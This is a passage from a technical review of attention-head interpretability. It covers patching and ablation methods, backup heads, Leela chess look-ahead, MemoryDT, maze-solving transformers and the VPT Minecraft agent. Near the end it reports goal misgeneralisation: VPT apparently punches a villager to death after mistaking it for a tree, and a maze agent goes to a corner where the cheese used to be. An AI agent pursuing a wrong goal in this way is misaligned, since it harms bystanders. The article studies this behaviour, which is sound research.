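To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median across the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something else must explain Ivory Coast's strong effect. Many other examples from the dataset don't clearly fit the pattern either, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

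### Is a head the right unit?

The line-width head suggests that a head can be too large a unit of analysis. A neuron in an MLP writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, the network needs other neurons to tell them apart, an arrangement known as superposition. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can tell its functions apart without help from other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't established whether the line-width head's functions can be told apart this way or only with help from other heads.

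Some heads do one job in several ways. In GPT-2 Small, "name mover" heads help complete sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Kelly". *Beyond Components* (2025) found several overlapping functions within such heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced what makes one of these heads attend to the right name. When the answer was the second name of the pair, four earlier heads marked it as the second item, but when it was the first name, the head depended on more general cues about sentence structure. The label "name mover" describes what the head writes in both cases, but doesn't explain why it attends to the right name.

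A function can also be spread over several heads. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*, 2025) trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could pass through any combination of the original heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well, and the features more often linked tokens with no obvious connection. Another experiment suggested that heads in different layers share some representations.

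This evidence is indirect because it depends on how well a replacement model can imitate the original. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple components, trained so that any given input needs only a few of them. Each component can extend across all the heads in a layer.

One head in that model looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several others in its layer also attend to recent tokens. Removing a single query component greatly reduced this attention in all of these heads, while removing any other query component had no visible effect. The heads mostly picked up different information from those tokens, which may allow the layer to carry more information than one head could. Studying only the most obvious head would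 therefore have revealed only part of the function.

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. They want a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear when several are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour doesn't quite qualify, because its strongest head is easy to recognise alone.

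*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids the uncertainty by using a task with a known solution. Its transformers predict sequences produced by several hidden factors, and the correct prediction requires a separate update for each factor. The network represents the factors in subspaces of the residual stream that are at right angles to each other. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found that transformers learn such representations from next-token prediction. One might expect the factors to have separate heads too.

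The ICML paper found that this need not happen. The task fixes only the total that the heads write into each subspace, and many combinations of heads can produce the same total. Suppose an earlier token must contribute 0.6 along some direction for the update to be correct. One head could attend to it with weight 0.6 and copy it at full strength. Or one head could attend with weight 0.8 and copy it at full strength, while another attends with weight 0.4 and writes it at strength −0.5. The total is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but neither head's heat map shows 0.6.

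The paper therefore introduces effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into one subspace. This can recover the predicted computation even when the individual patterns are unreadable. Heads may specialise, share a factor or work on several, depending on how the data is generated, the number of heads and the course of training.

The method works because the researchers know which factors the task involves. In an agent trained on real data, researchers would first have to find the relevant subspaces, and choosing the wrong ones could make an orderly computation look messy. Individual heads are still a convenient place to start, but a head that seems uninterpretable alone may be part of a larger computation that can be understood.

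### What feature descriptions still lack

A good description of an attention head should predict what the head will do on an example nobody has looked at. Luger and colleagues say they don't have such a description for the answer-selection head. If they did, another model could check it against every example in the dataset and flag the exceptions. "It attends to relevant content" is too vague to check this way, because almost any token the head attends to can seem relevant afterwards.

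Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to produce testable descriptions automatically by writing rules for when a feature in a head's output becomes active. A skip-gram rule requires one token or feature to appear somewhere before another, such as "If" before "then". An absence rule identifies what keeps the feature inactive. A counting rule depends on how often something appears.

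In GPT-2 Small, around 100 skip-gram rules described most of the tested features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. One feature became active at the "com" of a web address unless "twitter" also appeared, which drew attention away and suppressed the feature. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated the feature most strongly would probably miss this, because "twitter" makes strong activation less likely. Such interfering features appeared in 5% to 25% of the inputs that matched a skip-gram rule.

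The test was fairly easy. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the 100 inputs with the strongest responses against 100 with no response, and left out everything in between. A rule can do well on that comparison and still be wrong about many ordinary inputs.

QK attribution also doesn't account for competition between positions. It explains a single score, but the attention weight depends on the scores of all the other positions too. If a position that scores 5 joins three that score 2, 1 and 0, the weight on the position that scores 2 drops from 0.67 to about 0.05, although its score has not changed. This competition could let a head attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues studied only one pair of positions at a time, which can't reveal such a rule.

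Franco and colleagues accounted for the competition by looking for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would push the attention weight, after the softmax, below a threshold. They then asked one language model to describe each signal and another to judge the description. By their criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The criterion only requires a description to fit the signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text, so descriptions that pass may still be incomplete.

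Some heads may also be hard to describe briefly, because a query and a key can match along many directions at once. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break the match into single pairs of directions, but struggled to reproduce the original attention patterns with a reasonable number of pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small groups of directions that people can interpret. Luger and colleagues suspect that many attention features need only a few directions, but that some may need nearly all the directions available to a head.

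A feature dictionary never captures everything. Kamath and colleagues showed that a "correct answer" feature guided attention in a multiple-choice question, but they couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature because their autoencoders had missed much of the relevant information. For an agent, that earlier computation may be the most important part of the decision. Agents also work with long transcripts, and Luger and colleagues note that researchers know less about heads that attend over long distances, including those that may carry information from a model's initial instructions.

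## Testing a head's role by changing the network

Attributions can show what a head writes, but not whether the network's choice depends on it. To test that, researchers change the head's output and see whether the choice changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, combined several such tests to study the name movers' task in GPT-2 Small. A typical sentence mentions Mary and John together, then ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should complete it with the indirect object, "Mary". They scored each run by the logit difference, the model's pre-softmax score for "Mary" minus that for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

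| Test | What replaces the head's output | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | Does the behaviour survive without any output from the head? |
| Mean ablation | the head's average output over a set of prompts | Does it depend on the part of the output that varies between those prompts? |
| Resample ablation, or noising | the head's output on an altered prompt | Does it depend on what differs between the two prompts? |
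| Denoising | the original output, inserted into a run on the altered prompt | Is this output enough to bring the behaviour back? |
| Path patching | as in noising, but only along chosen routes | Which later component uses the output? |

### The replacement value

Zero ablation sets a head's output to an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which keeps whatever is the same across the reference prompts. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because the mean over sentences like the one above would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice.

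Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. Take a neuron with activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on a matching false one. If $m$ is the midpoint, $\Delta$ the false value minus the true value, and $v$ the replacement, the dose on the true statement is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 5 gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and setting it to 4 gives −1, which swaps them. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0 and gives −5, a signal for "false" five times as strong as the natural one, though the researcher meant only to remove information. For a neuron with values 1 and −1, zero ablation would give a dose of 0. The same arithmetic applies to a head's output along any one direction.

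### Patching in both directions

The altered prompt determines what activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds components that deal with the language. The test misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is.

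The result also depends on the direction of the patch. If the behaviour requires both head A and head B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. Noising therefore tests whether a head's output is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the two can diverge. In GPT-2 Small, denoising head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. They call the gap an interaction:

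$$0.294 - 2.575 = -2.281$$

It measures how much the head's effect depends on which prompt the rest of the network is processing. Here it is negative because other heads can supply the name when the network processes the original sentence. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Denoising most of them has almost no effect, because their output affects the answer only through other heads. When they are noised, however, all nine rank among the 26 most important heads.

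Larger changes to the prompt made the two rankings differ more. When the altered sentence only swapped the names, the rank correlation across heads was 0.919, where 1 means identical rankings. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

### Measuring how much a patch restores

Researchers often report the share of an effect that a patch restores:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{altered score}}{\text{original score} - \text{altered score}}$$

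If the original run scores 3.0, the altered run 0.6 and the patched run 2.4, the patch restores 1.8 of the 2.4 points lost, or 75%. But if the altered prompt swaps the names, its score may be −3.0. An intervention that destroys all information about the names then gives a score of 0, which counts as restoring 50%, so papers need to report the raw scores alongside the percentage.

Probabilities can also mislead because a patch can raise an answer's probability without raising its score. Suppose the scores are 5 for Rome, 1 for Paris and 1 for Berlin, with no other options. A patch that only lowers Rome's score to 1 raises the probability of Paris from about 2% to 33%. The difference between the Paris and Berlin scores stays at zero, which shows that the patch added nothing specific to Paris. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that either the choice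 of measure or the way of altering the prompt could change researchers' conclusions.

### Following a route between heads

Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends it only along direct routes to chosen components, and not through other heads. They worked backwards from the output:

1. Patching each head's direct route to the output identified three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.
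2. Patching routes into the name movers' queries identified four heads that steer them away from "John".
3. Patching routes into those four heads' values identified heads that detect the repeated name.

The full circuit has 26 heads. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every other head was mean-ablated. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out heads that matter, because the test never ablates any part of the circuit itself.

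### Redundancy and backup heads

Suppose a network scores 3.0 on a task. Removing head A alone lowers the score to 2.8, and so does removing head B alone, but removing both lowers it to 0. The two separate drops add up to only 0.4, although removing the pair lowers the score by 3.0. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 2.8 instead of 0.2. Testing every pair would reveal this, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

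When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then found eight other heads that directly affected the output once the name movers were gone, and called them backup name movers. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards spare capacity. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another case of compensation, the "Hydra effect", in which later components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed.

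*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer measurement of the same circuit. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When the name movers were removed but the backups were held at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the change in the backups was repairing some of the damage.

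Gong and colleagues also proposed a way to find backup heads without testing every group. They measure each candidate's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage instead lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. To use the method, researchers must already know which heads to remove.

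The word "backup" suggests heads that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this compensation is already present in the undamaged network. They found that a component's contribution to the answer changes roughly in a straight line with the dose:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, the component contributes −0.5 in the normal run, where $\lambda = 1$, and +1 when the upstream signal is neutral. The component follows the same rule in both runs, even though the change looks like compensation for the missing signal. They call a component with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. In four language models judging true and false statements, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. All seven heads that fitted the rule in Wang and colleagues' circuit were also counterweights.

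The copy-suppressing head L10H7 is a familiar example. With the name movers gone, it has less to suppress.

This doesn't explain every backup head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, while the effect of another, L10H2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the language model Pythia-410M one at a time. Suppression faded almost to nothing and the backup heads' response grew. But cutting only the ten heads' direct input to the backups did not trigger that response, so the backups must depend at least partly on other routes.

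Redundancy can even make removing more heads less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they patched the 26 circuit heads, but by only 3.68 when they patched all 144 heads. With the circuit damaged, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, so patching them too reduces the damage.

### States the network never enters

All of these tests can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Resampling is usually milder than zero or mean ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, but it still combines one head's output from one prompt with everything else from another.

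Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that always lie within a circle. If its radius is 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states. Patching the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. A neuron that fires only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 would never fire in a natural state, but it would fire in the patched one. If that neuron happens to push the output in the direction the researcher predicted, the experiment confirms the hypothesis through a mechanism the network never normally uses.

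Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including patching along an average difference and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, produce unnatural activations. Some of these are harmless because the unnatural part doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others could activate hidden pathways or change behaviour on untested inputs. Adding a penalty for unnatural activations to a method that learns which directions to swap made the activations more natural in a 7-billion-parameter model, without making the intervention less accurate. Researchers using simpler patches can at least check how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

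### From one prompt to another

Restoring a head's output can repair a behaviour on one prompt without having a comparable effect on another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts involved arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

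Removing five selected heads from Qwen lowered the log-probability of the correct clock time by 1.875, and that of correct answers to other kinds of prompt by at most 0.486. A probe could identify the type of task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. Many researchers would take these results as good evidence that the head helps select the operation.

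Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that required adding time into a matched prompt that required subtracting it. If the head carried "add", the patch should have made the addition answer more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but the rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same operation. Impossible answers also became more likely, so the patch had moved general context from one prompt to the other.

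Other controls used prompts with the same answer but different operations, the prompt's own activations, and random changes of equal size. Quirke also required the model's top answer to change, because a small shift in probability doesn't show that the model has switched operations. In the main results, all eight heads or groups of heads that repaired damage at the prompt's tokens failed the transfer test. For one Llama head, restoring its output repaired 100% of the damage, but moving that output to another prompt changed the log-probability by 0.001.

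These failures don't rule out a head that carries a reusable operation. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task, and the method may miss some mechanisms. As a check, Quirke added a known task direction to prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same direction never worked. A similar intervention overrode the instruction in a small transformer trained for the purpose, but in only one of three training runs.

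### When several heads share their values

The number of heads that researchers must remove also depends on the network's design. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share keys and values, which saves memory. Each shared set in Qwen2.5-7B serves seven heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use standard attention, and counted how many heads had to be removed to cause 80% damage.

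| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | 22 and 28 in the two larger models | 2 to 6 |
| Factual recall | 4 to 135 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the repeated-token task. The factual-recall figure for the smallest Qwen model is uncertain because the paper gives one removal in a table and eight in the text. Within Pythia, the number of removals also depended on which facts were used. The largest model needed 4 removals on all the facts it knew, but 93 on an easier set that all three models knew.

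Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than model size and that grouped-query models may be easier to study. Comparing Pythia with Qwen can't establish this by itself, because the two model families also differ in their training data and methods. Removing a shared set of values in Qwen disables every head that uses it, so one removal in Qwen isn't equivalent to one in Pythia.

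In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both names and facts. Removing a first-layer head affects every later layer, so it might disrupt the model's processing of the prompt in general. Removing a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but that control doesn't rule out general disruption. A better control would remove other first-layer heads and test unrelated tasks.

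### The minimum evidence for "this head does X"

A convincing claim about a head's role needs at least the following:

1. **A claim that could fail.** It should specify when the head acts, what it attends to and what it writes. Wang and colleagues checked that name movers copy names in general: the input name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.
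2. **Selective damage.** Replacing the head's output with a mean or resampled value should harm X more than other behaviours, and more than the same change to comparable heads. If little happens, the researcher should also remove likely backups before concluding that the head is unimportant.
3. **Patching in both directions.** The results should include raw scores, and any disagreement between the directions needs an explanation. Path patching should show which later component uses the output.
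4. **New prompts.** The description should predict what happens on inputs that played no part in finding the head. Wang and colleagues predicted that mentioning "Mary" twice would confuse the model. It then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead.

To support the claim that the head carries an operation the network can reuse, the head must also pass a transfer test like Quirke's, with the same controls. Passing only the removal test supports the narrower claim that the network's answer on these prompts depends on this head.

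## What has been explained in transformers that play games

The best-studied attention head in a game-playing transformer is L12H12, head 12 in layer 12 of Leela's policy network. Jenner and colleagues identified it in 2024. Two later papers tested it on other kinds of chess position, and both changed the description of what it does.

### A link from a future move to the present one

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that rules of thumb would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller, weaker Leela network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

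The network receives only the starting position, with no rook on h4. If it takes the rook move into account when choosing the knight move, its activations should contain information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be in the activations for h4, the square where the rook would land.

They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. Patching had the largest effect at the altered square in early layers, at the third move's target square (h4 in the example) in middle layers, and at the first move's target square (g6) in late layers.

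Jenner and colleagues measured the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

When they patched one head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. Its attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one for the first move's target square attending to the third move's target square. In the example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6, and the final state of g6 helps determine the score for the knight move. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability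 from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

The last piece of evidence was a probe built like an attention score. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on square $y$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the residual stream at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned parameters. The probe identified the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

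Jenner and colleagues also found that attention in 78 of 360 heads follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head could help the network work out what a rook on h4 would attack. In the heads for the piece making the third move, they cut attention to that move's target square. On puzzles with longer winning lines, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting attention in heads for other pieces had little effect.

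This is good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move, at least in some positions, but it doesn't fully explain the algorithm. The single weight in L12H12 had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, and the puzzles were an unusual selection. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in puzzles without this feature.

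### Which sequences the head responds to

Diogo Cruz followed this up in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* by sorting puzzles according to which moves share a target square. The example above belongs to group 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In group 123, all three moves land on different squares.

L12H12 was the most important head in group 112, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73, and it mattered less in the other groups. No single head had a strong effect in groups 122 and 123, while group 111 depended more on two heads in layer 11. So much of L12H12's apparently general look-ahead was a response to one kind of sequence, in which the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves to a different square.

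In longer puzzles, the same pattern can occur later. In group 11223, for example, it occurs on moves 1 to 3 and again on moves 3 to 5. Cruz found that the later match often takes precedence, with the head carrying information mainly from the fifth move's square to the first's. The head therefore depends on the pattern of squares but isn't tied to the third move. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when the line ends without one.

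Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per position. Cruz tested 609 puzzles in which Leela was split about evenly between two lines. Damaging the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which suggests that the network compares the lines. When both lines fitted the pattern, L12H12 carried information separately within each.

Cruz's main claim is that the network considers information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. The evidence for the seventh move is weak because the probe's accuracy was low, though higher than for a random network. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

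### Correct moves that the network drops

Both studies mainly used puzzles that Leela gets right, while Sandmann and colleagues looked at ones it gets wrong. They adapted the logit lens, a method that reads a network's provisional answer after each layer. Their version removes the output of all later layers but keeps those layers' normalisation steps, then passes the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In a tournament between these provisional policies, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network.

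In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 of them using Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, to ensure it could follow the winning line.

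Look-ahead turned out to work normally in these positions:

- Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, which faded after layer 11.
- Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.
- The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

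In one position, zeroing that weight lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. L12H12 was supporting the correct move, but Leela still played another. Someone who had found the head and confirmed its role could have wrongly predicted that Leela would solve the puzzle.

The override happens late. The model still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles after the final attention step, so in those cases the last MLP changed the answer, which studying attention heads alone would not show.

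As for why, 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used concepts such as king safety from the chess engine Stockfish, and calculated how much each layer's policy $\pi_\ell$ would change a concept on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

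If a layer gives probability 0.7 to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that lowers it by 20, the average change in king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and later layers moved towards safety.

They then steered the network at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 more and lost 129. Steering in random directions the same way did much worse, so the result depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the network.

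However, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so it must do more than undo a late override. It may make the network play more aggressively overall. The added vector was large, at half the typical length of the activations. A preference for safety is a plausible cause of the forgotten puzzles, but Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism behind it.

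They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the search Leela's policy learns to imitate also favours the wrong moves. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The training objective would therefore have rewarded the correct move, but positions like these were probably too rare for the network to learn the exception.

BT4, a newer Leela network, shows a similar weakness. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues approximated every attention and MLP layer of BT4 with sparse features, then suppressed features to see which moves they supported. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to features that overvalued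 a defensive role connected with the pawn on g2. The detailed diagnosis covers only one position, but it is consistent with the evidence from the forgotten puzzles, which came from a different method.

Researchers have also begun to examine attention heads in networks that imitate people. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's work on a head that suppresses "aimless" knight moves in a 5-million-parameter Maia-3 model.

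### MemoryDT

Unlike Leela, a decision transformer has an explicit setting for how well it should play, its target reward. Joseph Bloom trained MemoryDT partly to see how a network uses this setting. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes the agent, which has three layers with eight heads each. It starts at one end of a corridor next to a key or a ball, walks to the other end, and should turn towards the matching object. On the usual route, it sees the first object only at the start, so it has to use its memory.

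MemoryDT learned from 24,000 episodes played by another agent. In two-thirds of them, that agent acted much more randomly than usual, so the episodes included failures. When given a target reward of 0.90, MemoryDT goes to the matching object, and with a target of 0 it goes to the other one.

Changing the target reward also changes the attention maps. In one first-layer head, observation and action tokens attended to the starting observation when the target was 0.90. When the target was 0, observation tokens still did, but later action and target-reward tokens all attended to the same target-reward token. That token may be an attention sink, but the map isn't enough to confirm it.

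Activation patching gave a clearer result for the objects than for the target reward. Replacing the key with a ball in the starting observation changed the difference between the left and right scores from −0.066 to −8.275, and the relevant information moved directly to the position where the agent chooses its turn. The first report ended without a well-understood circuit.

It also left a difference in the agent's behaviour unexplained. In one of the four layouts, when the target is high, the agent hesitates at the end of the corridor, turns round to look at the first object again, and then goes to the right place. When the target is 0, it turns directly towards the wrong object 88% of the time. The network apparently has the information it needs in both cases, but uses it differently.

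The follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, explained part of the agent's input processing. Each observation token is a sum of learned vectors for facts such as "key at this position". Bloom ran principal component analysis on the vectors for the places where the first object can appear. The main direction, which Bloom called the instruction feature, separated keys from balls wherever they appeared.

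The feature led to the prediction that if the agent starts next to a key, adding two balls to the first observation should make it act as though it had started next to a ball. This combination never occurred in training. In most cases, these decoy balls produced 80% to 90% of the effect of actually swapping the object. Changing the feature directly had similar effects, and the decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same data.

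Adding a single decoy had less predictable effects. In one case, a key in one place produced 43% of the effect of adding both keys, while a key in another place produced 3%. Reversing the feature also didn't always reverse the agent's choice, which it should have done if the network were only checking whether the objects match. So the second report established what one direction in the input means, but not which heads use it or how the target reward changes the decision.

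### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Heads have a clearer role in transformers trained to solve mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, trained to write out the shortest path through a maze. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives the start and the goal. Stan solved 96.6% of the mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

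In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each connection's semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells that the connection joins, and copy the two cells there. If we colour the maze like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads mostly copies cells of one colour and another mostly copies cells of the other. Later in the input, Stan's heads attend five and seven places back instead.

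Spies and colleagues checked this with sparse autoencoders trained separately on the residual stream after the first layer. In Terry, each connection had its own feature. Stan represented each connection with a specific feature plus a general one for semicolons, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single direction had failed. Patching a head in Stan affected the features for the cells that the head copies, so two independent methods gave the same result about what the heads write.

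Changing a feature could make a model plan a path as if it were in a different maze, and adding a connection worked better than removing one. The models could also handle more connections than they had seen in training when the researchers switched on the extra features directly, but they failed when the same connections appeared in a longer input. This suggests that the internal map could hold a larger maze than the models could read from the input.

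This is one of the most complete accounts of what heads do in an agent of this kind. It explains how the network builds its map, but analyzing the heads at the semicolons doesn't show how later layers find a route through it.

### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, is much closer to a realistic agent. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from reward for making a diamond pickaxe. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines its four attention layers, which have 16 heads each. The agent can attend only to the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but takes 3 to 10 minutes to make the pickaxe.

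Across the 64 heads, attention concentrated on the last three or four frames and a few earlier ones, such as the moment a block broke. Jucys and colleagues speculate that the earlier frames help the agent keep track of its place in the task. Memory clearly matters in some way, because the agent barely managed to chop one log when they reset its memory at every step.

Some patterns came from the network and not from the game. One head attended to every fourth frame, and still did so when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times.

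In their most striking test, they placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and used invisible barriers to keep it there. VPT apparently mistook the villager for a tree trunk, and punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Another example is an agent that learned to go to the corner of a maze because the cheese had always been there. Jucys and colleagues thought of the villager test because vision models often rely on misleading cues. They didn't discover the behaviour by examining the attention heads, and their analysis doesn't identify a circuit that causes it.

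They also recorded an episode with the villager and removed each of the 8,192 attention outputs in turn, at every frame. Removing a single output changed the probability of attacking only when that probability was not already close to 0% or 100%.

Head 0.9 had the most influential outputs in the first layer. In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues (2023) had already linked a VPT head to attacking, but found that removing it barely affected the agent's performance. Other heads may have compensated, or the removed head may matter only in close decisions.

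VPT's randomness means that such tests require many episodes. In one early trial, the agent picked up the logs it needed, dropped them and went to find more trees. It took over 500 further episodes for that to happen again. Jucys and colleagues therefore compared action probabilities on recorded frames. This method is repeatable but doesn't show how a small change would affect a whole episode. They also studied only one checkpoint, and an agent from another training run might treat the villager differently.

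### Heads inherited from a language model

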